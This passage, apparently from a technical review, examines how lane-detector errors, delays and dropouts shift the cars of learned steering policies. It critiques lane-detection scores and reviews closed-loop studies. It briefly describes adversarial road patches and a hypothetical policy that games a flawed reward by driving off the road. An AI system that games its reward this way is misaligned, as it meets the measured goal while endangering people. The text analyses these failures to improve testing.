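In production cars, limits on how fast the steering can turn further reduce the effect of single-frame errors. Sato and colleagues calculate that even if one bad image made openpilot request 90° of steering, the car could move sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 72 km/h before the next image arrived. An attacker therefore has to mislead the detector over many images in a row.

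The pattern is similar in learned policies that steer directly from images. Ghalan and colleagues trained four of these by imitating an expert controller. To find out how much steering error the car could absorb, they assumed that an error Δδ stays the same for T seconds with no correction:

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

The paper estimates T, the time a steering error is held, as 1.85 seconds, based on when cars in its highway simulation began to leave the lane. At 8.9 m/s, a steering error of 0.84° held for that long moves the car sideways by the full 0.668 m allowed. The paper compares this 0.84° limit with the average steering error along the route. When the error on the single worst image was used instead, the test rejected policies that drove without leaving the lane.

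An uncorrected steering error is more dangerous than a constant detector bias because the sideways displacement in this formula grows with T², so the car moves sideways faster and faster. With a constant bias, the detector's readings still change as the car moves, so the policy brings it to a stable position. At 25 m/s, a fixed steering error of 0.84° would use up the same 0.668 m margin in about 0.66 seconds.

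### Dropout and delay

When the detector finds no lines, the effect on steering depends on what the software does next. If it substitutes an estimate of "centred and straight" in a bend of 500 m radius, and the car drives straight for one second at 25 m/s, the drift is approximately the distance travelled squared, divided by twice the radius, or 25² / (2 × 500) = 0.625 m.

That is less than 0.735 m, but the car is now pointing 2.9° away from the lane direction and moving outwards at 1.25 m/s. Even if the detector recovers at that moment, the car needs time to turn back. If it can reduce its outward speed by 3 m/s every second, it drifts another 0.26 m and crosses the line.

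Repeating the last reading can be worse. Suppose the lines disappear while the car is travelling parallel to a straight road, 0.3 m left of centre. The policy keeps receiving "0.3 m left" and holds 0.015 radians of right steering. By the formula for a held steering error, the car crosses the centre and touches the right-hand line in less than 0.8 seconds.

The length of each gap therefore matters more than the share of images lost. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) represents missed obstacles with a two-state Markov chain, a random process that switches between "detected" and "missed". One setting fixes the share of time spent in each state, and another fixes the average length of each stay, which can be as long as ten seconds. A lane detector that loses the lines 10% of the time could do so in gaps of 0.1 seconds or in gaps of one second.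 In the bend above, a 0.1-second gap causes 6 mm of drift, a hundredth of the drift from a one-second gap.

Delay matters when the car is moving back towards the centre of the lane, because the policy keeps steering for a position the car has left. It has no effect on a car that has settled on a straight road, because the old reading is still correct. With the gains used here, the car's side-to-side swings start to grow when the total delay exceeds about 0.21 seconds at 25 m/s. At 10 m/s the limit is 0.52 seconds, because the car covers about 5.2 m during the delay in both cases.

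Slow hardware can use up much of that margin. Without a graphics card, UFLDv2 needs 67 to 125 milliseconds per image at full resolution. Smoothing the position estimate by averaging the last five readings, at 20 images per second, adds another 0.1 seconds of delay.

The steering mechanism adds its own lag. *Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) shows, for a hand-designed controller, that when a path's curvature changes, this lag prevents the car from following it exactly. The paper compensates by steering according to the curvature at a point further ahead. If the curvature comes from a lane detector, steering then relies more on the distant image rows, where an error of one cell corresponds to the largest distance on the road.

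### When the detector takes one line for its neighbour

If the detector reports the next line to the left as the car's own left line, the estimated lane centre moves half a lane width to the left, as in the earlier slot example. In a 3.6 m lane, this 1.8 m shift puts the estimated centre on the real left line, so the policy steers to centre the car on that line.

That is almost two and a half times the 0.735 m limit. The policy in the example would immediately command 5.2° of steering, more than the tyres could deliver at 25 m/s, so the simple model can't predict the car's path. But even if the car limits its sideways acceleration to 3 m/s², it touches the line after about 0.7 seconds. Sato and Chen also warn that this mistake makes a car deviate strongly, and note that the usual accuracy scores don't account for which line is which.

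They also write that a car can stay centred as long as the detected lines are parallel to the real ones, even if the detected lines are in the wrong place. That is true if the two lines move apart by equal amounts, because their midpoint stays the same. If both move 0.2 m to the left, the car drives parallel to the lane but settles 0.2 m left of the lane's centre.

### How one deviation affects the next detection

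In practice, b and c depend on where the car is, because each movement of the car changes the camera's view. The analysis so far has ignored this. If the detected lane shifts to the right, the car steers right, and the following images show more of the road on that side. Sato and colleagues had to account for this when designing their attack, so they recalculated every image from the car's simulated position.

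The detector may also handle the new view badly. Most driving images come from cars near the lane centre, so a detector may learn to underestimate large offsets. Suppose it reports only half of the true offset, plus the earlier 0.2 m bias. The reading becomes 0.5e + 0.2, and the settled position moves from −0.41 m to −0.82 m, beyond the line. If the reading did not change at all as the car moved sideways, nothing would stop the drift. Li and Okhrin's neural perception module, which was trained on few images from near the lane's far edge, may have had a milder version of this problem.

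A policy that learns from images also needs training examples of how to recover when it drifts. Ghalan and colleagues first trained a policy on an expert's driving, then let it drive the route. When it drifted, they used the expert controller to find the correct recovery and added the new images to the training set. They repeated this until the policy stayed within the lane.

Small differences in a planned path can also lead to very different outcomes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studied learned policies that plan a path from camera images. For one policy, planned paths were typically closer to the human driver's path in runs that ended in a collision (1.2 m away) than in completed runs (2.0 m). Smoothing the plans changed their average distance from the human path by only 3 cm, but raised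 the policy's closed-loop driving score from 23.1 to 39.6. For lane features too, the size of an error measured on recorded images isn't enough to predict where the car will end up.

### What the policy learns from a faulty detector

The calculations above assume that the detector's errors appear after training. If the same constant errors are present during training and the reward uses the true state, the policy can learn to cancel them. The policy gets the highest reward at the real lane centre, where the detector always reads 0.2 m and 1° too far left, so it learns to drive straight when it receives those values. This corresponds to a δ₀ of about 1.2° in the equation for a learned policy.

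The correction then becomes part of the policy. If a technician realigns the camera and both biases disappear, the car settles 0.41 m to the left of centre. If the biases change sign instead, it settles 0.82 m to the left and crosses the line. The car's offset depends on the difference between the bias on the road and the bias in training, so a more accurate detector can make this policy drive worse. When the bias varies between training runs, a policy without memory can cancel only the average bias.

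If the reward also comes from the faulty detector, the policy instead learns to drive off centre, in this example 0.2 m to the right. Its training scores don't show this offset because they contain the same error. A penalty for accumulated error would only make the policy hold the wrong position more precisely.

Mistaking one lane line for its neighbour distorts the reward much more. Under the lane-centring reward described earlier, a correctly centred car would receive nothing because its detected offset would be 1.8 m, beyond the 1.5 m cut-off, while a car driving on the line would receive the maximum.

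*BLIP-FusePPO* (2025) trains a lane-keeping policy with a reward based partly on lane position and speed and partly on the output of BLIP, a model that relates images to text. Errors in BLIP could therefore change what the policy learns even if the lane position is exact. Adding an accurate term to a reward reduces the effect of a biased one but doesn't remove it. If a reward penalises the squared true offset and the squared detected offset equally, a 0.2 m bias in the detected offset still moves the best position by 0.1 m.

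The policy also influences which detector errors occur, because it controls where the car goes. If the software sets the offset to zero whenever the detector finds no lane lines, a policy rewarded for small detected offsets can get the maximum reward by driving where no lines are detected, including off the road.

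## Does a better lane-detection score mean better driving?

On normal roads, a car usually stays closer to its lane centre in scenes where its lane detector scores higher. The scores are much less useful for choosing between detectors, and they predict little once an attacker has altered the road surface. Most of the evidence comes from *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022), which used a hand-designed controller, so its results don't directly concern learned policies. However, Sato and Chen interpret part of their data as a sign that better scores may go with worse driving.

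### What accuracy and F1 measure

The TuSimple benchmark compares each detected line with a hand-marked line in a set of image rows. A detected point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the marked point in the same row. For one line:

accuracy = rows with a correct point / all rows compared

The F1 score deals with whole lines. A detected line is correct if its accuracy is above 0.85, and F1 then combines precision P and recall R:

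F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R)

Sato and Chen consider CULane's overlap test almost equivalent. F1 is still the most commonly used score for lane detection, according to *LanePerf* (2025).

Sato and Chen object that nothing justifies the values 20 and 0.85, and that a row far ahead counts as much as one just in front of the car. Suppose the benchmark uses the camera from the earlier example and compares 23 rows, one every 10 pixels from 30 to 250 pixels below the horizon. A 20-pixel error is then 12 cm on the road in the nearest row and 1 m in the farthest. If both detected lines are 20 pixels too far left in every row, accuracy is 100%, but the lane appears to point 1.1° to the left. With the policy gains used earlier, the car would settle 0.24 m left of the centre.

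F1 can also be too strict. If a detector traces a line exactly out to 21 m but finds nothing in the four rows beyond, the line's accuracy is 19/23, or 83%. The line counts as a miss under F1, although its near points are enough to calculate the lateral offset and heading error.

The scores give the outer lines the same weight as the two lines beside the car, although missing an outer line doesn't affect lane keeping. TuSimple also pairs each detected line with the labeled line it fits best, so a line in the wrong UFLD slot can still get a full score.

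### How the 2022 study measured driving

Sato and Chen found no suitable dataset with both marked lane lines and driving data, so they made one, Comma2k19-LD. They randomly chose 100 one-second scenes driven at more than 48 km/h from Comma2k19, a collection of recorded commutes, and marked the left and right lane lines by hand in all 2,000 images.

Sato and Chen tested UFLD and three other detectors, all trained on TuSimple. SCNN labels pixels, PolyLaneNet predicts the coefficients of a cubic curve, and LaneATT adjusts candidate lines. In each scene, openpilot's MPC chose the steering based on the detector's lines. A kinematic bicycle model then calculated the simulated car's path from its steering angle, its wheelbase and the speed in the human driver's recording. For the next step, Sato and Chen warped the recorded image to show the road from the simulated car's new position.

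This loop gives the study's main measure, End-to-End Lateral Deviation (E2E-LD):

E2E-LD = max |Lₜ − Cₜ|, for t up to T_E

Lₜ is the car's sideways position at time t, and Cₜ is the position of the lane centre there. T_E was 20 images, or one second. Lower values are better.

Running this loop throughout a detector's training would take too much computing, so the study also proposes Per-frame Simulated Lateral Deviation (PSLD). The detector processes one image, and the controller steers for one step on the result. After that, the simulated car follows the true lane centre without using the detector:

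PSLD = (1/T_p) × max |L̃ₜ − Cₜ|, for t from 1 to T_p

L̃ₜ is the simulated position, and T_p is the number of steps.

For the attack tests, Sato and Chen placed a patterned patch on the road in the simulated images. The patch was 3.6 m wide and 36 m long and began 7 m ahead of the car. They computed the pattern separately for each detector, to push the car left in 50 scenes and right in the other 50.

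### What the four detectors did

The paper's text misquotes several results, so the values below come from its tables. They were calculated with the original thresholds of 20 pixels and 0.85.

| Detector | Normal: accuracy | Normal: F1 | Normal: E2E-LD | Attack: accuracy | Attack: F1 | Attack: E2E-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UFLD | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
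| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

UFLD kept the car closest to the lane centre on normal roads, though the average deviations for all four detectors were within 3 cm of each other. Under attack, UFLD's average deviation more than tripled to 0.58 m, and LaneATT's was 0.72 m, just short of the 0.735 m at which a car that started in the lane centre would touch the line.

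### What the negative correlation means

For each detector, Sato and Chen calculated the Pearson correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, between each of the two scores (accuracy and F1) and E2E-LD across the 100 scenes. On normal roads, every value was between −0.55 and −0.65. They conclude that some recent gains in accuracy and F1 may not have improved driving and "may have made it worse".

The negative correlation supports the opposite conclusion. A lower E2E-LD is better, so the correlation means that the car stayed closer to the centre in scenes where the detector's accuracy was higher. The paper's argument would hold only if Sato and Chen had reversed the sign of E2E-LD before calculating the correlation, and they don't mention doing so. They call UFLD's 0.18 m the "highest" E2E-LD, apparently meaning the best, which may explain the confusion.

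Sato and Chen give the same interpretation in the version published at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in its supplement, and on their project website. In the supplement, they cite the "strong negative correlations" as confirmation of their findings.

A correlation of −0.6 is useful, but it accounts for only about 36% of the variation in E2E-LD between scenes. It is also calculated across scenes for one detector at a time, so it can't show which of two detectors will lead to better driving.

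The misreading also affected Sato and Chen's search for thresholds that would make F1 more useful. They tried values from 5 to 50 pixels and from 0.5 to 0.9, then chose the pair with the highest correlation, although the pair with the most strongly negative correlation would have predicted driving best. For normal roads they chose 5 pixels and 0.9, which almost no detected line satisfies, so F1 was between 0.01 and 0.10. The search therefore doesn't show whether better thresholds exist.

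### Where scores and driving disagree

The comparison between detectors is better evidence that a higher score doesn't always mean better driving. On normal roads, SCNN's accuracy was 15 percentage points higher than PolyLaneNet's and its F1 was 0.34 higher, yet the car using SCNN deviated 1 cm more. A designer who chose by score would have rejected PolyLaneNet, even though the car using it deviated least under attack. The comparison covers only four detectors, so it shows that choosing by score can fail but doesn't establish a general rule.

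Scores measured under attack were not much better at predicting driving performance. During the attacks, PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 of the four detectors (0.13) but also the smallest deviation. Across scenes, the correlations between accuracy and E2E-LD ranged from −0.27 to 0.08, and only those for UFLD and PolyLaneNet were statistically significant.

The 20-pixel threshold probably explains part of this. A point 25 pixels from the marked line and one 250 pixels away count as equally wrong, although the second can move the estimated lane centre much further. Once an attack has pushed most points past the threshold, accuracy can't distinguish moderate errors from severe ones.

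Sato and Chen found a similar problem on 30 clips from TuSimple, scoring only the two lines beside the car. Under a patch attack, SCNN had the highest accuracy of the four detectors, at 58%, compared with 53% for PolyLaneNet and 36% for UFLD. But in the images they show, the patch bent SCNN's lines heavily, while PolyLaneNet's stayed roughly parallel to the real ones. PolyLaneNet's lines may have bent less because each is a cubic curve, which can't bend as freely as a line assembled from separate pixels.

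The attack results don't establish a fixed ranking of the detectors by robustness, because the patches were different for each detector. A larger deviation could mean that the detector is more fragile or that the method of computing the patch worked better against it.

### Do PSLD and bird's-eye distances predict driving better?

The supplement also tests a simpler alternative, the average distance between detected and real lines after projection onto the road. In the table below, "bird's-eye distance" is the version that averages absolute distances, and PSLD uses T_p = 10. Both measures are errors, so if they are useful they should correlate positively with E2E-LD, while accuracy should correlate negatively.

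| Detector | Normal: accuracy | Normal: PSLD | Normal: bird's-eye distance | Attack: accuracy | Attack: PSLD | Attack: bird's-eye distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | −0.65 | 0.93 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| UFLD | −0.58 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| PolyLaneNet | −0.60 | 0.49 | 0.47 | −0.27 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| LaneATT | −0.57 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

PSLD had no general advantage over accuracy on normal roads when the signs of the correlations are read correctly. Its average correlation of 0.59 was about as strong as accuracy's −0.60. Accuracy was the better predictor for three of the four detectors, including UFLD.

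Sato and Chen write that the bird's-eye distances are better than accuracy and F1, but on normal roads that is true only for SCNN. They suggest that distant points dominate these distances because detection errors are largest there, while the controller depends more on the road close to the car. Giving distant points less weight might help, but they see no systematic way to choose the weights without simulating the controller.

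Under attack, PSLD correlated with E2E-LD far more strongly than the other metrics did, at 0.93 or more, and it ranked all four detectors in the same order. Because the car had left its recorded path, Sato and Chen ran the closed-loop simulation up to each image and calculated PSLD from there. Some of the agreement is built in, because the car's position already reflects the earlier detection errors that also determine E2E-LD. Running the simulation also removes the saving in computing that PSLD was meant to provide.

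The PSLD values are hard to reconcile with the formula. UFLD's average under attack is 0.62 m. With T_p = 10, that would put the car 6.2 m from the lane centre within half a second, but its largest deviation in the full runs averaged 0.58 m. A constant scaling factor would leave the correlations unchanged, but the PSLD values can't be taken as distances the car will move.

### What happened after further training

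The four detectors had been trained on TuSimple images, so their errors might have come from the change of camera and roads. To check this, Sato and Chen trained them further on another 100 Comma2k19 scenes, using openpilot's detections as the correct answers.

| Detector | Normal accuracy, before → after | Normal E2E-LD, before → after | Attack E2E-LD, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.21 → 0.20 m | 0.48 → 0.52 m |
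| UFLD | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.18 → 0.18 m | 0.58 → 0.62 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 → 0.93 | 0.20 → 0.13 m | 0.38 → 0.54 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.21 → 0.14 m | 0.72 → 0.71 m |

On normal roads, driving improved clearly with the two detectors whose accuracy rose and hardly changed with the two whose accuracy stayed the same. This is further evidence against the claim that better scores made driving worse. But nearly equal scores did not produce equally good driving, since all four detectors ended with an accuracy of 0.92 or 0.93 while their deviations ranged from 0.13 to 0.20 m.

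Three of the four detectors deviated more under attack than before. PolyLaneNet gained the most accuracy but also lost the most robustness, as its deviation rose by 0.16 m. The supplement still describes it as the most robust detector, but the supplement's table now shows SCNN deviating slightly less, at 0.52 m against PolyLaneNet's 0.54 m. An engineer who checked only accuracy on normal roads would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss of robustness.

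### How far these results apply

The controller is the most important limitation for this topic. Sato and Chen expect the choice of controller to make little difference, because lane centring only requires following a smooth line. That assumption is less safe for a learned policy, whose gains affect how far a given detector error moves the car. The ranking of detectors could also change if one policy responds mainly to offset errors and another to heading errors.

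One second may also be too short to show the full effect of lasting errors. At 48 km/h the car covers about 13 m in that time, while the car in the earlier model needed about 25 m to complete most of its shift after a constant error appeared. The result also depends on where the human driver had placed the car at the start, since the controller often overshot the centre while correcting the car's position.

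The tables don't include a run in which the controller uses the hand-marked lines, so it isn't clear how much of UFLD's 0.18 m comes from detection and how much from the controller or the starting position. The images are also approximate, because the warped recordings contain only what the original camera captured. The bicycle model leaves out tyre slip.

All four detectors are now old, and none uses earlier frames. Openpilot's own detector does, which should make it less prone to jumps between frames. Newer detectors such as GFSR score much higher than UFLD on CULane, but the 2022 results cannot be used to convert that gain into centimetres of deviation.

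### Later work on lane-detection scores

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, accept that a deviation in metres can be more meaningful than F1, but object that it ignores the surroundings. Drifting half a metre towards a pavement with pedestrians is more dangerous than drifting towards an empty verge. They propose a safety score from 0 to 1, based on how far ahead the detector finds both lines and how far the detected lane centre is from the real one. The required range is the distance the car needs for an emergency stop, plus 10%:

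d = 1.1 × (v·t + v²/2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the braking deceleration. If the error in the lane centre uses up more than 80% of the room beside the car, the score also depends on what the car would drive into and how fast.

The safety score can be 0 even when F1 is high. In one constructed case, a car travels at 100 km/h and the detector finds the left line for only 30 m. Precision is about 100% and recall about 75%, which gives an F1 of about 86%. The safety score is 0 because the car would still be moving at 65 km/h after 30 m of hard braking.

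They also ran UFLD and LaneATT in ten 10-second CARLA scenarios. On two rural roads, UFLD's safety scores were nearly the same, 0.47 and 0.49, but its F1 was 0.43 on one and 0.13 on the other. They conclude that F1 isn't suitable for assessing safety. But their F1 is unusually strict. It counts any point more than 10 cm from the real line as wrong, so a 0.3 m error ruins the score even though it hardly matters on a motorway.

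F1 agrees with the safety score more closely in the full results than in these examples. The correlation between the two across the ten scenarios, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.7 for each detector. LaneATT had the higher F1 in all ten scenarios and the higher safety score in eight. But no detector steered a car in this test, so it only compares two scores based on recorded detections.

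The 2025 revision of the safety score also covers the detection of other road users. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, tested it on 159 simulated crash scenarios. The test, again without a closed loop, used a statistical model of a lane detector instead of a real one. Lane F1 averaged 0.87 and lane safety averaged 0.54. They report that F1 and safety agree in most scenarios, but in some F1 is high even though the situation is dangerous.

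Some papers now report closed-loop tests alongside the older scores. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports accuracy and F1 for lane detectors, and also includes CARLA runs with openpilot and LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model.

### Evidence from learned driving models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison with a policy that steers by lane features. The closest evidence comes from end-to-end models, which plan a path directly from sensor data. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight of these models' scores on recorded data with their results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator.

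The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path predicted the driving score poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36. As with E2E-LD, a negative correlation is desirable because smaller errors should go with better driving, but one this size could easily arise by chance with so few methods (p = 0.43). A combined score that accounts for collisions, staying on the road and progress along the route reached 0.90. This resembles the idea behind PSLD, that a score should reflect how an error affects the car. It doesn't show that lane accuracy would also predict driving poorly, because a planned path and a detected lane line are different outputs.

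Closed-loop tests can also mislead. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the model's steering and steers towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of frames, which can hide a model's failure to correct its own drift.

Two learned models were run again on ten routes with this function switched off. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). Under the default controller, a car that ignored its sensors and steered towards the next route point at a constant speed scored 48.57.

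## How strongly do learned policies depend on their lane features?

No published experiment reliably measures how strongly learned policies depend on their lane features. Several policies have kept to their lane using imperfect lane estimates, but either they also had exact information about where to drive from another source, or nobody ran them on the true state for comparison. The firmest conclusion comes from a simple argument rather than a measurement. If a policy gets its lane position only from the detected offset, a constant error in that offset shifts the car by the full size of the error.

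### Three ways to measure dependence

A tester can run the same trained policy twice on the same routes, once with the true state and once with the detector's output:

D = J(π, ŝ) − J(π, s)

π is the policy, s is the true lane features and ŝ is the detected ones. J is a measure of driving error, such as the average E2E-LD over all routes. With that measure, a D of 0.1 m means that switching to the detector added 0.1 m to the car's largest deviation, on average. Unfamiliar input confounds this replacement test. A policy trained on exact values has never received flickering or missing readings, so it may drive badly for that reason, and more training could fix the problem without any change to the detector.

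Error injection needs no detector. The tester adds one type of error to one feature and increases its size step by step:

Dⱼ(ε) = J(π, s + ε·uⱼ) − J(π, s)

The pattern uⱼ is an error of unit size in feature j, such as a constant value or a new random value in every image, and ε scales it. Varying ε gives a curve for each feature that shows how large the error can get before the car leaves its lane.

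Real errors rarely affect one feature at a time, which confounds tests that change each feature separately. In the earlier example of a road seam that looked like a bend, the errors in the three features partly cancelled. Replaying a real detector's recorded errors in all features at once avoids this problem but doesn't show which feature matters most.

On a straight road, a constant offset error shifts where the car settles by the full size of the error if the detected offset is the policy's only information about the car's position in the lane. This was true of the earlier linear model, and it holds for any policy that settles, whether or not it is linear or has a memory. If the detector places the car 0.2 m too far left, the policy receives the same inputs as it would from an error-free detector in a car 0.2 m further left, so it steers the same way. If a test finds a smaller shift, the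 policy must be getting position information from another input, such as a camera image or a map.

The third measure is the derivative of the action with respect to each feature:

∂δ/∂sⱼ ≈ [π(sⱼ + h) − π(sⱼ − h)] / 2h

Here δ is the steering angle and h is a small change in feature j. Apart from their sign, the derivatives for offset and heading error are the gains k₁ and k₂ of the earlier model. This measure is easy to compute because the car doesn't have to drive. Multiplying each derivative by the detector's typical error in that feature makes features with different units comparable.

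Because of feedback, a policy with a larger derivative reacts more strongly at first but may still keep the car closer to the lane centre. In the earlier model, doubling the offset gain k₁ to 0.1 radians per metre halves the shift that a 1° heading error causes, from 0.21 m to 0.10 m, but raises the effect of random 0.2 m offset noise from about 5 cm to 6.5 cm. The derivative is also uninformative for a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, because it is zero almost everywhere even though a small error can still change which action the policy chooses. None of the studies described below reports these derivatives.

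### Separating detector error from unfamiliar input

To remove the confounder from the replacement test, a tester must also train a policy on the detector's output, which gives four combinations. The distances below come from the earlier worked example, in which the detector always reads 0.2 m and 1° too far left and the training reward uses the true state.

| | Tested on the true state | Tested on detector output |
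|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true state | A: 0 m | B: 0.41 m right of centre |
| Trained on detector output | C: 0.41 m left of centre | D: 0 m |

If each letter stands for the driving error in that cell, the result of the replacement test splits into two parts:

B − A = (D − A) + (B − D)

D − A is the harm that remains after the policy has trained with the detector, and B − D is the harm that this training removes. In this example, D − A is zero because the policy learns to cancel the constant error, so the whole 0.41 m comes from unfamiliar input. If the detector instead lost the lines at unpredictable moments, the policy would lose some information that training could not restore, and D would stay above A.

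Cell C shows whether the policy has become tied to one detector's faults, as it has here.

The comparison works only if the reward comes from the true state in both rows. Otherwise the two policies learn different goals. Each row also needs several separately trained policies, because reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from the same set-up.

No study described here fills all four cells for the same input.

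### Replacing the true map in CARLA

*Privileged to Predicted* (Özsüer, Akgün and Güney, 2023) came closest to a replacement test on lane information. It used ROACH, a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator. ROACH normally gets an exact overhead map from the simulator, as a stack of 15 black-and-white images. Each image is 192 pixels square and covers 38.4 by 38.4 m, so one pixel is 20 cm wide. One image shows the road, one the lane lines and one the desired route. The rest show vehicles, pedestrians and the zones where a light or sign requires the car to stop.

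They trained a network to draw the road and lane-line images from three cameras. On validation data, its lane lines had an overlap of 0.756 with the real ones (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover), and its road area had 0.924. When the same network also had to find vehicles and pedestrians, the lane-line overlap fell to 0.132.

Özsüer and colleagues then tested the trained agent, without fine-tuning it, on the better network's predicted road and lane-line images instead of the exact ones. All other inputs stayed exact, so the first two rows of the table below are cells A and B. The other rows are agents that they trained from scratch with different inputs. The driving score combines route completion with a penalty for infractions, and the spread is the standard deviation over three runs.

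| Agent | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact map | 0.778 ± 0.192 | 0.927 ± 0.159 | 0.785 ± 0.089 |
| Same agent, predicted road and lane lines | 0.729 ± 0.196 | 0.844 ± 0.228 | 0.813 ± 0.011 |
| Trained without road and lane lines | 0.868 ± 0.119 | 1.109 ± 0.126 | 0.768 ± 0.070 |
| Trained with a predicted route (one run) | 0.484 | 0.574 | 0.883 |
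| Trained with only a rough target location as its route | 0.018 ± 0.012 | 0.027 ± 0.011 | 0.858 ± 0.041 |

The driving score fell by 0.049, or about 6%, when predictions replaced the exact images. With three runs and standard deviations near 0.19, this estimate is very imprecise. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is −0.39 to 0.49, so the true effect could be zero or a loss of more than half the score. With this much spread, a study would need about 250 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. Comparing the same trained agents run by run could require far fewer, but the paper reports only averages and standard deviations.

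More importantly, the agent may not have been using the lane lines. The desired route is a detailed path that the simulator calculates from its own road network, so it already shows where the car should be. Özsüer and colleagues noticed that the agent kept driving even when the predicted road and lane lines were very poor, and suspected that it relied on the route and ignored the road and lane-line images.

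To check whether the original agent ignored the two lane-line images, they trained a new agent without them. It scored 0.868, which they take as confirmation. The improvement over 0.778 is well within the noise. The result shows that an agent can drive well without the lane lines, but not that the original agent ignored them. Blanking or scrambling the two images while the original agent drives would test this more directly.

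Removing the detailed route had a much larger effect. An agent that received only a blurred mark at the next target location scored 0.018, even though it still had the exact road and lane lines. This is the only difference in the table that clearly exceeds the spread between runs.

A policy that steers by lane features uses the offset and heading error to determine where to go, as ROACH uses the desired route. The small drop from 0.778 to 0.729 is therefore not a reason to expect such a policy to tolerate lane-detection errors. The agent trained with a predicted route, which scored 0.484 after twice the usual amount of training, is a better comparison. But that score comes from a single run, and the route predictor is designed to work from exact road and lane-line images. The result belongs in cell D and has no matching cell B, so it can't show how much of the loss came from prediction errors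 or how much training with a predicted route had already removed.

An agent may also ignore a useful numerical input. Özsüer and colleagues replaced the map of stop zones with a single yes-or-no value that told the agent when a red light applied to it. The agent never scored above 0.05 when they added this value to the list of measurements such as speed, but it scored 0.747 when they filled a whole map image with the same value. They suspect that the agent relied mostly on the images and ignored the list of measurements. The same could happen in lane-keeping policies that receive lane features alongside a camera image, so a list of a policy's inputs is not enough to establish which ones it uses.

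The map predictor was also far less accurate early in an agent's training than on the validation images, as the agent drove into positions that hardly occurred in the predictor's training data. This makes cell D harder to fill than it looks, because a policy that trains on detector output encounters the detector's worst errors early on, when it also drives worst.

### Policies that learned from detected features

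The Duckietown agents of Li and Okhrin are closer to the design in question, because they steer by a detected offset and heading error. The main agent trained on the output of a classical image-processing module, plus two inputs that were exact during training but came from the module afterward. It mostly belongs in cell D. Li and Okhrin do not report how it drives when given the true state.

They compared it instead with a hand-designed PD controller that received the true state. Each drove 100 episodes on each of five simulated tracks. They also compared the agent with the version mentioned earlier, which gets its offset and heading from a convolutional neural network (CNN). The table shows the median results over 60 seconds, converted to average distances from the lane centre in centimetres. The lane is 23 cm wide.

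| Track | Learned policy, first comparison | PD controller on the true state | Learned policy, second comparison | Learned policy with CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Normal 2 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Plus track | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Zig-Zag | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| V track | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

On three of the five tracks, the learned policy stayed closer to the centre with detected features than the PD controller did with exact ones. Detection errors may still have hurt the learned policy, because the two controllers differ in many ways and the policy might have done better on the true state.

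The results also vary more than the medians suggest. On the Normal 2 track, the learned policy's average deviation is 5.0 cm in one comparison and 2.8 cm in the other, and the paper doesn't explain why. This 2.2 cm gap is several times larger than any difference between the two perception methods.

The module's root-mean-square error was 4.6 to 6.7 cm, as reported earlier. The robot is slightly narrower than 16 cm, so when it is centred it has about 4 cm on each side before it touches a line. A constant offset error of 4.6 cm would have put it over the line, yet its average deviation was usually around 3 cm. Most of the module's error must therefore have varied over time, or the policy had learned to cancel a constant part during training. The experiment shows that this policy can tolerate large errors that change quickly, but not whether it can tolerate lasting ones.

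The comparison with the CNN shows that simulation can miss differences between policies that appear on real robots. In simulation, the two learned policies performed almost equally, and neither left the drivable area in the median episode. On real tracks, the CNN-based car needed human help 14 times, 11 of them on lanes only 16 cm wide, where there was almost no room for error. On the robot with the 0.2-second image delay, the CNN-based policy could not complete a straight section and a single curve, while the main agent usually recovered after poor turns.

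Both policies had the same structure, but Li and Okhrin trained them separately, and only the main agent learned to overtake. Part of the difference on real tracks could therefore come from the policies, not just from the CNN's training images.

They also ran the main agent on three real robots and compared it with a hand-designed controller that used the same perception module. The learned policy drove up to 65% faster and left the road only once. In these runs, the perception module supplied both the policy's input and the measurements of lateral offset. A constant error in the module would not appear in the measured offset, so the lane-position figures can't reveal it.

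In another experiment, Li and Okhrin (2023), in *Vision-based DRL Autonomous Driving Agent with Sim2Real Transfer*, trained a policy to keep its lane while following another robot. The policy again used a detected offset and heading error, while the hand-designed controller it was compared with used the true state. Over ten simulated episodes of 50 seconds, the median results correspond to an average distance from the lane centre of 2.2 cm for both, but the average heading error was 3.2° for the learned policy and 1.0° for the controller. When the leading robot braked and accelerated abruptly, the heading errors were 4.0° and 1.1°.

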